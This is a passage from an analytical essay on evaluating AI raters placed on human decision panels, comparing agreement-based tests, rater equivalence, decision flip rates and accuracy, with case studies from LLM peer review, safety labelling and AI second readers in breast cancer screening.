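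Omar and colleagues tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every LLM can process every medium, so there were 201 pairings of an LLM with a dataset. With a standard prompt that had the LLM reason before answering, 71 pairings (35%) passed, and with each LLM's best prompt, 95 (47%) did. Results depended more on the dataset than on the LLM. Every LLM passed at inferring star ratings from restaurant reviews, and none passed at judging how persuasive a text was. In 49 of the 71 passes with the standard prompt, the mixed panel agreed more than the human panel did, so the AI rater was more consistent with the people than a typical human rater was.

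Some evidence suggests that more consistent raters also tend to be more accurate, although this need not be so. In simulations with 200 cases and known answers, the test accepted 98% of AI raters that were more accurate than the simulated people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. One of the real datasets, which contains images of objects and animals, also has known answers. On it, the test accepted eight of the nine combinations of LLM and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

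The test is much less informative when people barely agree. An AI rater that assigned labels at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, because there was little agreement for it to reduce and the margin was wide. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. The test also cannot detect errors that the AI rater shares with the people.

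### How many people an AI rater is worth

Resnick and colleagues propose a way to measure how good an AI rater is, rather than only whether it passes a replacement test. Their measure, rater equivalence, is the smallest number of people whose combined judgement scores as well as the AI rater's. For each case, they set aside one person's label as the target and predict it from the label of one other person, then from the labels of two others, then three, and so on. They plot the average score against the number of people. The rater equivalence is the number of people at which this curve reaches the AI rater's score against the same targets.

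One case study is a classifier that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. With its probabilities adjusted to match how often people saw an attack, it had a rater equivalence of 7.63. A classifier of the credibility of news events scored only 0.48, so a company could do as well by asking one person about 48% of the events and assuming the usual answer for the rest.

An AI rater can look several times better than it is if the researcher combines the human labels poorly. Reddit's vote totals predicted which of two images a person would prefer about as well as the labels of 2.39 people did when an optimal method combined those labels. With a cruder method, which used the share of people who chose an image as the probability that the next person would choose it, the figure rose to 11.41. The cruder method treated one person's choice as near-certainty, so its predictions scored very badly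 whenever the next person disagreed.

Rater equivalence measures how well an AI rater, working alone, predicts people's labels. It may be the most useful of these measures for a company considering replacing the whole panel, but it doesn't show how often the panel's decisions would change if the AI replaced only one member.

### A rater that passes and still changes decisions

An invented case shows how poorly all these measures can reflect the number of changed decisions. Three people label 300 answers "safe" or "unsafe". They agree unanimously on 240, labelling half safe and half unsafe. They split two to one on the other 60, with a majority for "safe" on 30 and for "unsafe" on 30, and each person is in the minority on 20 of these. An AI rater agrees with the people on all 240 unanimous answers but sides with the minority on all 60 split ones.

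Suppose two people on a panel vote "safe" on an answer and one votes "unsafe", and an AI rater that votes "unsafe" replaces one of them at random. If it replaces the person who voted "unsafe", nothing changes. If it replaces either of the others, the panel has two votes for "unsafe" and the decision flips. The panel is split two to one in every case, so its observed agreement stays the same, even though two of the three possible replacements reverse the decision.

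Over the 300 answers, this AI rater flips 40 decisions, or about 13%. Krippendorff's alpha stays at 0.73 because the observed disagreement is unchanged, and so is the overall mix of labels, since the split answers lean equally often each way. The AI rater agrees with each person on 87% of answers, as often as the people agree with one another. It differs from the person it replaces on the other 13%, and each of those differences flips a decision, the most flips possible at that level of agreement.

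This AI rater passes AltRA-Test, because the substitution gap is zero and the margin is 0.1 × (1 − 0.73), or about 0.03. It would also pass the Statistical Turing Test with any reasonable margin, although the company would need a fourth person's labels to set that margin. Scored by agreement, the AI rater has a rater equivalence of one person.

The alternative annotator test doesn't detect the problem either, because it counts ties in the AI rater's favour. Suppose A and B vote "safe", while C and the AI rater vote "unsafe". With A held out, the AI rater agrees with C and A agrees with B, so each matches half of the remaining people. The same happens with B held out. With C held out, neither the AI rater nor C matches anyone. Every comparison is a tie, so the AI rater's average advantage probability is 1, the highest possible value. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* proves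 that an ideal AI rater, one that always gives the majority label, also reaches 1, so in this example an AI rater that votes "unsafe" scores the same as one that votes "safe".

| | Sides with the minority on split answers | Sides with the majority on split answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with each person (87% between people) | 87% | 93% |
| Krippendorff's alpha with the AI rater (0.73 without it) | 0.73 | 0.82 |
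| Average advantage probability | 1 | 1 |
| AltRA-Test | Passes | Passes |
| Equivalence version of AltRA-Test | Passes | Fails |
| Agreement with the old panel's decisions | 80% | 100% |
| Decisions changed, out of 300 | 40 | 0 |

The equivalence version in the table is a stricter test that Omar and colleagues propose for studies of how people's opinions vary. It rejects any AI rater that raises agreement too much, because such a rater hides some of the variation. That makes sense for their purpose, but here the test rejects the AI rater that changes no decisions and accepts the one that changes 40.

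Supporters of these tests can reply that they are meant to preserve the signal people share, and that a panel split two to one shares little. The AI rater in the example gets all 240 clear answers right by human standards. It is also unlikely to exist, because it would have to work out which way each majority leaned and then vote the other way. An AI rater whose judgments consistently match those of a minority of the population is more plausible, and Omar and colleagues simulated one. It rarely passed when the larger group made up most of the pool, though its chances improved as the groups approached equal size.

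Collecting more labels per answer helps for the same reason. If ten people split seven to three, an AI rater that agrees with the three disagrees with 70% of the people, while two people drawn at random disagree only 47% of the time. Adding the AI rater to the panel then lowers agreement, which the tests can detect. The tests still miss the problem only in the closest splits, such as three to two on a panel of five.

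This reply answers only part of the objection. A company also has to decide whether to release the split answers, and it may care about them most. Omar and colleagues are themselves concerned with labels for training and evaluating models, which require one label per item. If that label is the panel's majority vote, the AI rater in the example has changed 13% of the labels. To expose this problem, the company can use the votes it already has to report the AI rater's agreement with the majority separately for unanimous and split answers. In the example, the two figures would be 100% and 0%. Even a plain comparison with the old panel's decisions, which these tests are meant to improve on, distinguishes the two AI raters, with agreement of 80% and 100%.

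Reporting results by group can reveal a similar problem. On a dataset of conversations that 123 people had rated for safety, four LLMs passed AltRA-Test when Omar and colleagues drew panels from all the raters. When they drew panels from each of 13 demographic groups separately, only one LLM passed in every group. The other three all narrowly failed among Latinx raters. With so many groups, some narrow failures may be due to chance, but the pooled test did not reveal them.

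### Whether AI raters and people find the same cases hard

An AI rater's effect on a panel depends on where its disagreements fall, so it matters whether AI raters struggle with the same cases as people. Nakamura and colleagues found that, in the political science tasks, LLMs disagreed more with people, and with one another, on the texts that divided the human coders. When they clarified a vague coding rule, agreement rose among the people and between people and LLMs. They conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and rules, which affect both kinds of rater.

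Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, reach nearly the opposite result for summaries of news articles. They took 1,600 summaries that eight people had scored for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, and had 17 LLMs score them on the same four aspects. They fitted one statistical model to the people's scores and another to the LLMs' scores, each predicting a score from the summary's quality, the rater's strictness and the aspect being scored. They count a summary as hard to judge on an aspect if its actual scores are far from the predicted ones.

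The correlation between people and LLMs was 0.372 for their estimates of quality but only 0.145 for their measures of difficulty. The gap was wider when Cong and colleagues compared the three human experts with the seven largest LLMs, with a rank correlation of 0.69 for quality and 0.09 for difficulty. These LLMs' scores resembled the experts' fairly well, but which summaries the experts found hard barely predicted which ones the LLMs would find hard. Consistency with the article was harder for LLMs than for people, and coherence was harder for people.

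The two studies differ in ways that may explain the conflict. The LLMs that scored the summaries were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, while the political science study included much stronger ones. Choosing between two labels under a written rule is also a different task from giving a score out of five. And the summary study measures difficulty by how far scores differ from a model's predictions, which isn't quite the same as whether raters disagree. Assuming either pattern for a new task without checking would be risky.

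If an AI rater finds the same cases hard as people do, its disagreements will tend to fall on cases where its vote decides the outcome, as replacement X's did. So if two AI raters disagree with people equally often, the one whose difficulties are more like people's will probably change more of the panel's decisions.

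## The case for judging AI raters by the decisions they change

On the decision view, an AI rater is safe to put on a panel if the panel still makes the same decisions, or changes only those that matter little. The argument is that the panel affects people through its decisions. If a panel releases a chatbot answer containing dangerous instructions, a person who follows them suffers just as much whether the vote was unanimous or two to one. When a conference rejects a paper, the scientist who wrote it loses the publication, whatever any single reviewer thought of it.

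The same error by an AI rater can therefore do a lot of harm or none. Calling a dangerous answer safe does no harm if two people outvote the AI rater, but if they split, the AI rater's vote decides and the answer is released. A small bias can also do a lot of harm if many cases lie near a cutoff.

Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, show that the size of a bias poorly predicts its effect. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, and changed only the section in which authors state how they used AI. Several AI reviewers gave lower ratings when the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments. The researchers then simulated a conference in which a single AI reviewer accepts the top 27.4% of papers, and put this statement in one accepted paper at a time. Where the rating penalty was statistically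 significant, the reviewer rejected these papers 8 to 18 percentage points more often than when it rated them again unchanged.

One of the reviewers, Jev, gives a probability for each possible rating. When the researchers ranked papers by Jev's probability-weighted average instead of its most likely rating, the figure rose to 77 points, although both rankings came from the same reviews. The averages separate papers so finely that a small penalty drops most accepted papers below the cutoff.

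### What to count

The flip rate is the basic measure of effect, but it combines changes that a company may value very differently. Suppose a panel of three people releases 700 of 1,000 answers, and one of three AI raters then takes a seat on the panel. The table assigns a loss of 10 units to releasing an answer the people would have held back, and 1 unit to holding back one they would have released.

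| | Newly released | Newly held back | Net change in releases | Flip rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 8% | 440 |
| Rater 2 | 0 | 80 | −80 | 8% | 80 |
| Rater 3 | 20 | 0 | +20 | 2% | 200 |

Rater 1 changes 80 decisions, but the panel still releases 700 answers, so a company that watched only its release rate would not notice the changes. Rater 2 has the same flip rate, but its weighted error is less than a fifth of Rater 1's. Rater 3 flips a quarter as many decisions as Rater 2, but its weighted error is more than twice as high. The weights are a value judgement, and the company should choose them before it sees the results. Using them also assumes that the human panel was right, which the company can check only if it eventually learns the right answers.

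Release rates do put limits on the flip rate, but loose ones. If the old panel releases a share r of answers and the new panel a share s, then

|r − s| ≤ flip rate ≤ the smaller of r + s and 2 − r − s

When both panels release 70%, anything from 0 to 60% of the decisions could have changed.

Flips can also all go in the same direction. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) gave GPT-4o the reviews of 230 ICLR 2025 papers and had it recommend accepting or rejecting each one. It matched the conference's decision on 72.6% of them. It recommended rejecting the other 63, all of which the conference had accepted. This pattern can't be seen from the agreement rate alone.

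The company should also measure the share of cases in which the AI rater's vote was decisive. When the AI rater has replaced a panel member, this share is an upper limit on the flip rate. It is easier to measure than the flip rate because the company can count splits among the other members after deployment without knowing how the replaced member would have voted.

### Recomputing decisions from stored votes

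The easiest design to run, and the weakest, uses only votes the company already has. The company deletes the AI rater's vote from each case, applies the aggregation rule to the remaining votes, and counts the decisions that change. This assumes that the other members would have voted the same way without the AI rater, and that a fixed rule turns votes into decisions. It also compares the panel with a smaller one that may tie, although the company usually wants to know what a person in the AI rater's seat would have done.

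Conferences have no fixed rule for turning scores into decisions, because an area chair, the senior researcher who oversees a paper's reviews, also weighs the reviewers' arguments. Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues (2026), in *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking*, therefore estimated one. From a sample of 1,000 ICLR 2025 submissions, they took the papers with at least four reviews and fitted a model that predicts acceptance from the mean and variance of a paper's scores. Then they removed one review at a time and counted the decision as flipped whenever the predicted chance of acceptance crossed 50%.

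The flip rate was 2.4 percentage points higher for papers near the acceptance boundary than for other papers, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 4.5. The calculation covered every review, but an analyst could run it on AI reviews alone. Epstein and colleagues call the flip rate a proxy that does not identify the causal effect of a review. An area chair who hadn't read the review might have decided differently for reasons that a mean and a variance can't capture.

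A better comparison is to replace each panel member with the AI rater in turn. The AI rater judges cases that a full human panel has already decided. The analyst substitutes its vote for A's and recomputes the decisions, then does the same for B and C. The average of the three flip rates is the rate for replacing a randomly chosen member, and the separate rates show whether it matters who is replaced. This design still assumes that members vote separately and that the people who judged the test cases resemble those who will later sit on the panel. The second assumption fails if the company tests with careful experts and then deploys the AI rater alongside hurried crowd workers.

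In *ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024), five people rated each of 3,500 short explanations of answers to commonsense questions, on criteria such as whether the stated facts were true. When one of the stronger LLMs replaced a randomly chosen person, inter-annotator agreement stayed the same or rose on most criteria, so by that standard these LLMs resembled the people. The researchers then drew smaller panels from the same five people, took majority votes with and without an LLM, and correlated the results with the majority vote of all five.

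Adding an LLM to two people raised the correlation by 0.019, to 0.83, while adding a third person instead raised it to 0.89. Adding an LLM to three people lowered the correlation slightly. The correlation with four people was 0.91, and adding an LLM raised it by 0.004. This last panel is the closest to a real substitution, because the LLM replaces one of the original five people.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the LLM because the third person is one of the five whose majority serves as the target. That person's vote therefore affects both of the variables being correlated, while the LLM's vote affects only one. Ties may explain part of the drop when the LLM joins three people, because four votes can split evenly and Brassard and colleagues broke ties in favour of the better label. A correlation also does not show how many labels changed or in which direction, though the same votes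 would have been enough to work out both.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) simulated mixed peer-review panels in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They took three human and three AI reviews of each of 53 papers from *Nature* and related journals and combined them into panels of three, with every mix of human and AI reviewers. Scientists from the relevant fields had judged each criticism in the reviews. The most useful criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, and no other panel member had raised them.

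| Panel | Criticisms per paper | Useful criticisms that no other member raised |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 25.8 | 3.9 |
| Two people, one AI reviewer | 21.4 | 3.9 |
| One person, two AI reviewers | 17.1 | 3.5 |
| Three AI reviewers | 12.7 | 1.8 |

Replacing one person with an AI reviewer did not reduce the amount of useful criticism by this measure, but replacing all three halved it, mainly because the AI reviewers repeated one another. The limit of five criticisms per AI review probably also lowered the figures for panels with more AI reviewers.

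The simulation measures a panel's reviews, not whether a journal would accept the paper. The journals had published every paper in the sample, so the simulation had no rejections to examine. Two panels can raise different criticisms and reach the same verdict, or raise the same criticisms and disagree about whether they justify rejection, so equal scores of 3.9 are compatible with almost any flip rate.

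### Comparing similar cases

Often no case has two sets of votes, but an analyst can look for pairs of similar cases in which only one had an AI rater. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) did this for ICLR 2024, in the early days of LLM use by reviewers. They used a commercial detector to estimate that at least 15.8% of the reviews were written with AI assistance. They matched each paper that had exactly one such review to a paper with the same number of reviews, all human, and the same scores on all but one. For example, a paper with human scores of 6 and 5 and an AI-assisted score of 8 could match one with human scores of 6, 5 and 7. If several papers qualified, they chose the one with the most similar abstract and reviews in content.

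The conference accepted papers with an AI-assisted review 3.1 percentage points more often than their matches. For borderline papers, whose shared scores averaged between 5 and 6, the gap was 4.9 points (p = 0.024 for both results). AI-assisted reviews scored papers only 0.14 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 10, than human reviews of the same papers. When the two scores differed, the AI-assisted one was higher 53.4% of the time. If the estimate is right, a bias that hardly shows in the scores changed the outcome for about one borderline paper in twenty, which is the kind of harm that motivates the decision view.

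The estimate assumes that matched papers differ only in whether a reviewer used AI. But reviewers who use AI may already be busier, less expert or more generous, and their papers would then have had a favourable review anyway. "AI-assisted" also covers everything from corrected grammar to a review that an LLM wrote in full. The result is also a net change, so a rise of 3.1 points could mean that 3.1% of papers gained a place and none lost one, or that 10% gained a place and 6.9% lost one.

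Sharma and colleagues compared the influence of AI-assisted and human reviews at ICLR in 2024 and 2025. AI-assisted reviews matched the final decision 73.8% of the time and human reviews 77.7%, which the researchers take as a sign that human reviews are more influential. This inference is shaky because a review can match the decision (success) without having changed it (decisiveness).

They also looked at meta-reviews, in which area chairs explain their recommendations. For papers with the same average and spread of scores, the odds of acceptance were about 24% higher when the meta-review showed signs of LLM use. But an area chair may decide first and use an LLM only to write up the decision, so the LLM may not have caused any of these acceptances.

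### Assigning cases at random

Random assignment deals with hidden differences between cases, because chance alone determines which ones involve AI. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference. For 16,877 papers, the authors had agreed that reviewers could use LLMs. The trial moved a random 1,686 of these papers to reviewers who had to work without LLMs. Reviewers of the remaining papers could be allowed to use LLMs to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper.

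ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others. These figures give a 95% confidence interval of about −2.7 to +1.7 percentage points for the effect of permission, which excludes the 3.1-point rise estimated for ICLR 2024.

Many reviewers broke the rules, which would shrink any effect. In a survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used an LLM, and 36.5% of those with permission reported a use their policy prohibited. But the policies changed behaviour. A detector classed 59% of sampled reviews as human-written for papers moved to the ban, compared with 37% for papers that were not moved. At nearly four reviews per paper, that is a difference of just under one AI-assisted review per paper, close to the contrast in the ICLR 2024 study. So rule-breaking probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the two results, and the randomised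 result deserves more weight. Neither study tested an AI reviewer with a vote of its own.

Even with perfect compliance, a trial like this measures only the net change in decisions, because each paper goes before one panel. Acceptance rates of 27.0% and 26.5% are compatible with AI changing anywhere from 0.5% to 53.5% of decisions. To count the changed decisions, the company needs two panels to judge the same cases, and it needs to know how often two human panels would disagree. Kim, Yoon and colleagues cite experiments at NeurIPS, a third machine-learning conference, in which two committees independently reviewed about a tenth of the submissions. The committees reached different decisions on about 26% of these papers in 2014 and 23% in 2021. If a panel with an AI rater disagreed with a human panel on 25% of papers, it would be doing no worse than a second human panel.

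The strongest design is therefore to pick cases at random, assign people to panels at random, and have two human panels and one mixed panel judge each case. The AI rater's effect is how much more often the mixed panel disagrees with a human panel than the two human panels disagree with each other. This is expensive, so most companies could afford it only for a sample of cases.

Random assignment can also detect effects that recounting votes would miss. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a randomised experiment at ICLR 2025 in which an LLM sent some reviewers private comments on their reviews. The LLM had no vote to delete or replace, but reviewers could revise their reviews in response to its comments. Measuring the LLM's effect therefore requires comparing these reviewers with others who were randomly assigned to receive no comments.

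### Objections and replies

A flip rate depends on the panel as much as on the AI rater. Replacement X flipped ten decisions under majority vote but none when release required unanimity, and a harder mix of cases can raise the flip rate even if the AI rater hasn't changed. A defender of the likeness view would prefer a measure that stays the same for a given rater from one panel to the next.

The reply is that a company deploys an AI rater on a particular panel and can adjust the flip rate for many of the changes it expects. If it has stored the individual votes, it can recalculate the flip rate under a new decision rule. If the mix of cases shifts, it can reweight the flip rates for each type of case. For example, an AI rater that flips 20% of decisions on borderline cases and none elsewhere has an overall flip rate of 2% when a tenth of cases are borderline, and 6% when three-tenths are.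 New panel members are harder to allow for because the company has no votes from them yet.

Another objection is that the decision view seems to approve of an AI rater that everyone ignores, because its flip rate is zero even if it votes at random. Peer review may offer a milder example, if area chairs are discounting AI reviews. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI-generated reviews of 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had at least one of each. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the average human score ranked the accepted paper higher about 82% of the time, and the average AI score about 71%. But only 21% of the conference's reviews were AI-generated, so the human average will usually have drawn on more reviews, which would make it a better predictor even if area chairs weighed all reviews equally.

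The decision view is right that an AI rater does no harm while people ignore it. But the absence of flips is evidence of good judgement only if the rater was sometimes decisive, which the decisive share shows. If it was decisive on 150 cases and flipped none, the company can be 95% confident that it would flip fewer than about 2% of such cases.

Sample size is the most serious difficulty. If an AI rater causes one harmful release per 1,000 answers, a test on 300 answers has a 74% chance of containing no such release. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, the company needs about 3,000 answers with no harmful release. Randomised trials that compare acceptance rates need far larger samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point change in an acceptance rate of 27%, a conference would need about 31,000 papers in each group, which is more than the 24,661 that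 ICML 2026 received in total.

A company that uses majority vote can collect far fewer extra human votes by checking only the answers on which the other members split, since no others can flip. If the two people on a panel of three split on 15% of 3,000 answers, the company needs a third person's vote on only about 450. This gives the same flip rate as collecting all 3,000 votes, provided that members vote separately and the third person doesn't know which answers are in dispute. The company can keep doing this after deployment. The check will miss dangerous answers that both people call safe, but the panel would have released those whether the third member was a person or an AI.

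## The case for judging AI raters by whether decisions improve

Suppose a panel of three people releases five dangerous answers in every thousand. If an AI rater takes a seat on the panel without changing any decisions, the panel still releases all five. If the AI rater closely resembles the people, the panel will probably still release most of the five, because the rater tends to share their mistakes. On the correctness view, a company should therefore want evidence that the panel gets more cases right with the AI rater than without it.

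The flip rate still matters here. When a yes-or-no question has a right answer, every changed decision either corrects a mistake or introduces one. If q is the share of changed decisions that are corrections, the panel's accuracy rises by q × flip rate and falls by (1 − q) × flip rate, so

change in accuracy = flip rate × (2q − 1)

An AI rater that flips 10% of decisions raises accuracy by 6 percentage points if 80% of the flips are corrections, and lowers it by 6 points if only 20% are. An AI rater that flips 2% can't move accuracy by more than 2 points either way. A company that insists on a low flip rate therefore limits both the harm a bad AI rater can do and the benefit it can get from a good one.

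### Cancers that human readers miss

Breast screening is the best test of this view, because later diagnoses can show whether the panel was right. Researchers sort the cancers by when they are diagnosed. The panel finds a screen-detected cancer by recalling the woman for further tests. An interval cancer is diagnosed after a clear screen but before the next appointment, often because the woman notices symptoms. A next-round cancer is found at her next routine screen, three years later in the UK.

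Human readers miss some interval cancers at the earlier screen. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, radiologists reviewed earlier mammograms from a Swiss screening programme and classed 31.1% of the interval cancers as potentially missed. At the earlier screen, readers had discussed 26.1% of the interval cancers in a consensus conference, which is held for doubtful cases, but still had not found the cancer. Normally, about 10% of cases are discussed this way.

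Other interval cancers gave no reason for recall on the earlier images. Radiologists who reviewed 46 interval cancers for *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* judged that 41% were true negatives of this kind.

If an AI rater flags a cancer that the human panel missed, a test of how closely the rater matches the panel would lower its score. But most of the flags that only the AI rater raises could also be false alarms, and only later diagnoses can distinguish these from real cancers.

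### An AI second reader, before and after arbitration

The fullest evidence comes from *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. The researchers selected 50,000 women from two National Health Service (NHS) centres in London, most of them screened in 2016. They analysed 45,602 and excluded the rest, mainly because the AI tool could not process their images, such as those showing implants.

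The researchers built the human panel from the recorded decisions of the two people who originally read each mammogram. For the mixed panel, they replaced the second reader's decision with the AI tool's. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases from the two panels under their own centre's rules. One centre sent only disagreements to arbitration, while the other sent every case that either reader wanted to recall. With 39 months of follow-up, the researchers knew of 723 women with cancer.

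The table shows the share of women with each type of cancer whom each panel recalled, and the panel's specificity, which is the share of women without cancer whom it did not recall. The "Before arbitration" figures count a woman as recalled if either reader recalled her.

| | Human panel, before arbitration | Mixed panel, before arbitration | Human panel, after arbitration | Mixed panel, after arbitration |
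|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancers (352) | 100% | 99.1% | 92.6% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 32.4% | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers (235) | 12.8% | 34.0% | 5.5% | 8.1% |
| Specificity (44,879 women) | 91.3% | 88.2% | 96.5% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the mixed panel flagged 124 of the 371 interval and next-round cancers, and the human panel flagged 51. After arbitration, the figures were 31 and 21, so the AI tool had lost most of its advantage in finding cancers early. Arbitration also removed most of the false alarms, cutting them from about 5,300 to 1,400 for the mixed panel and from about 3,900 to 1,600 for the human panel.

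Over all 723 cancers, the mixed panel recalled nine more women with cancer than the human panel did, and it raised over 100 fewer false alarms. The researchers conclude that the mixed panel was non-inferior, meaning that it was not worse by more than a preset margin of five percentage points. That margin is generous for specificity, since five points would be more than 2,200 extra false alarms, and the researchers note that they could have tested a narrower one. The observed difference between the panels was much smaller than the margin.

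The mixed panel needed half as many initial readings but 53% more arbitrations (5,283 compared with 3,449). Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the other. The researchers estimate that total reading time would still fall by 36% at one centre and 44% at the other if an arbitration took five times as long as a single reading.

Anyone who had tested the AI tool alone would have expected a bigger improvement in decisions. Xi and Golden (2026), in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, describe a companion study of the same tool. Their employer, Google, developed the tool. On its own, the tool found more cancers than the original first readers and flagged 25% of the interval cancers that double reading had missed.

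### What the arbiters threw out

The arbiters overruled 2,400 of the AI tool's recalls. Of these women, 93 had cancer (13 screen-detected, 28 interval and 52 next-round cancers). That is about 4%, compared with 20% of the women the mixed panel did recall. So it was reasonable to be much more doubtful about this group as a whole, but the arbiters couldn't pick out the 93 women who had cancer.

One reason is that the AI tool often pointed to the wrong place. Experts had marked the cancer's true location for 84 of the 93 women:

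| What the AI tool marked | Women |
|---|---|
| Only the cancer | 24 |
| The cancer and other areas | 20 |
| One of several cancers, but not another | 4 |
| Only the wrong place | 36 |

In the last group, the tool correctly flagged the woman but marked the wrong place on the image, so an arbiter who saw no cancer in the marked area was reading the image correctly. These misplaced marks also make the figures before arbitration look better than they should. Working alone, the tool flagged 27% of the women with interval cancers but marked the right place in only 16%. *Missed and true interval cancers* found a similar problem with another AI model, which marked the right place in 35% of its cases and the wrong place in 24%.

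False marks may have distracted the arbiters even when the tool had found the cancer. The tool averaged 1.27 false marks per case in the 93 dismissed cases, compared with 0.52 across all women with cancer. Earlier mammograms may also have influenced the arbiters. They had one to compare in 75% of the dismissed cases, but in only about half of all the cases they arbitrated for the mixed panel. A spot that hasn't changed in three years looks less worrying, and the arbiters knew that the tool didn't use earlier images. The study didn't test either explanation, for example by hiding the earlier images from some arbiters.

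### How the old readings shape the comparison

The human panel scored 100% for screen-detected cancers before arbitration by definition. These are the cancers that the original process found, and it could find one only if at least one of the two readers flagged the woman. The AI tool could at best match that score.

The reverse applies to interval and next-round cancers, which by definition the original process failed to diagnose. The human panel can be credited with detecting one only if an original reader flagged the woman and the process then dismissed her case or cleared her after further tests. A comparison on these cancers alone therefore favours the AI tool, so it is fairer to compare the panels on all 723 cancers. On all of them, the mixed panel led by 65.4% to 55.7% before arbitration and by 49.2% to 48.0% after it, and the second gap could be due to chance.

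The original first readers also expected another person to read after them. They might be more or less careful if they knew the second reader was an AI tool, and old records can't show which. The researchers repeated the arbitration for both panels instead of reusing the old outcomes, so any effect of study conditions should apply to both. But the arbiters could see which cases had an AI opinion, and only one of the 22 had used AI before. With more experience, they might get better at telling the AI's correct flags from its incorrect ones.

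### Adding an AI reader to two people

In the GEMINI study, when de Vries and colleagues used their AI tool as an additional reader, it could turn a "no recall" into a recall but never the reverse. Of 10,889 women, it flagged 1,345 whom the ordinary process had not recalled. Human arbiters recalled 55 of them, and 11 had cancer. These 11 cancers added about 10% to the 106 that the ordinary process had found. Arbiters in the ordinary process had already decided against recalling four of the 11 women.

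The arbiters decided not to recall the other 1,290 women, most often because nothing had changed since an earlier mammogram (54%) or because the marked area looked benign (30%). They spent no more than 30 seconds on 63% of the reviews. These quick reviews led to only seven recalls, but three of the seven women recalled had cancer.

Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, report a similar arrangement in Germany. Two radiologists and an AI tool independently read the mammograms of 15,356 women, and a consensus conference considered every woman whom any of the three had flagged. Adding the AI tool raised the number of women considered from 1,403 to 2,264 and the number recalled from 689 to 838. The tool was the only reader to flag 10 of the 115 cancers found, a gain of 9.5% over double reading.

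Consensus conferences sometimes treat AI flags differently from human ones. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives figures from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with nearly 55,000 women. The table shows them alongside figures from the other two studies, and its last column is calculated from the first two.

| Who flagged the woman | Recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 women flagged |
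|---|---|---|---|
| AI, after ordinary reading did not recall her (GEMINI) | 4.1% | 20% | 8 |
| AI only (Germany) | 17% | 7% | 12 |
| AI only (ScreenTrustCAD) | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only (ScreenTrustCAD) | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |

In the Swedish trial, a flag from the AI tool alone led to a recall about a third as often as a flag from one radiologist alone, yet it led to a cancer diagnosis about twice as often. This suggests that the conference applied a stricter standard to the AI tool. But the tool may have produced a few convincing flags and many false ones, which the radiologists sorted well, so the result doesn't prove that the dismissed AI flags included many cancers. The trial's researchers acknowledge that the signs the AI tool picks up may be less obvious to people, and they planned to check for interval cancers once enough time had passed.

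Lehnen and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the AI tool replaced one radiologist instead of joining as a third reader. The smaller panel would gain the 10 cancers that only the AI tool found but miss four or five others, for a net gain of five or six. However, the cancers gained and missed may not be equally dangerous. The nine invasive cancers that only the AI tool found were all of a slow-growing type, while the 13 that it missed included four of an aggressive type called triple-negative. Some slow-growing cancers would never have harmed the woman, so finding more of them isn't always a benefit. These numbers are too small to show which panel is better.

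An AI rater's effect on decisions also depends on the panel's rules. De Vries and colleagues modelled 17 arrangements of one tool, varying its role and the threshold for flagging a case. One would have cut recalls by 12.2%, while another would have raised them by 12.0%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, also concludes that whether AI raises or lowers recalls seems to depend on the threshold and on how the panel settles disagreements, rather than on the algorithm.

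### When people correct an AI rater more often

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) shows that people can be better at catching an AI rater's mistakes and still make worse decisions with it. In this experiment, four radiologists each acted as second reader for 220 women, who had 95 cancers between them. The second reader saw the first reader's marks and made the final decision. The experiment randomised whether those marks came from an AI tool or a person, and whether the second reader knew which.

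When the first opinions were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI opinion as after a human one. This was mostly because second readers rejected the AI tool's false alarms. Telling them who the first reader was also raised the share of first-reader errors they corrected, from 13.6% to 19.1%.

Final decisions were nevertheless less accurate after an AI opinion (80.8% against 85.0%). The AI tool raised many more false alarms than the human first readers did, and the second readers' extra corrections didn't make up for them. The second readers also dismissed 13 correct AI flags but no correct human ones. In six of these dismissals, the second reader didn't know who had made the marks, so distrust of AI can't be the whole explanation. Sossavi and colleagues suggest other possible reasons: the tumours were faint, false alarms had overloaded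 the readers, or the AI tool had drawn its boxes badly.

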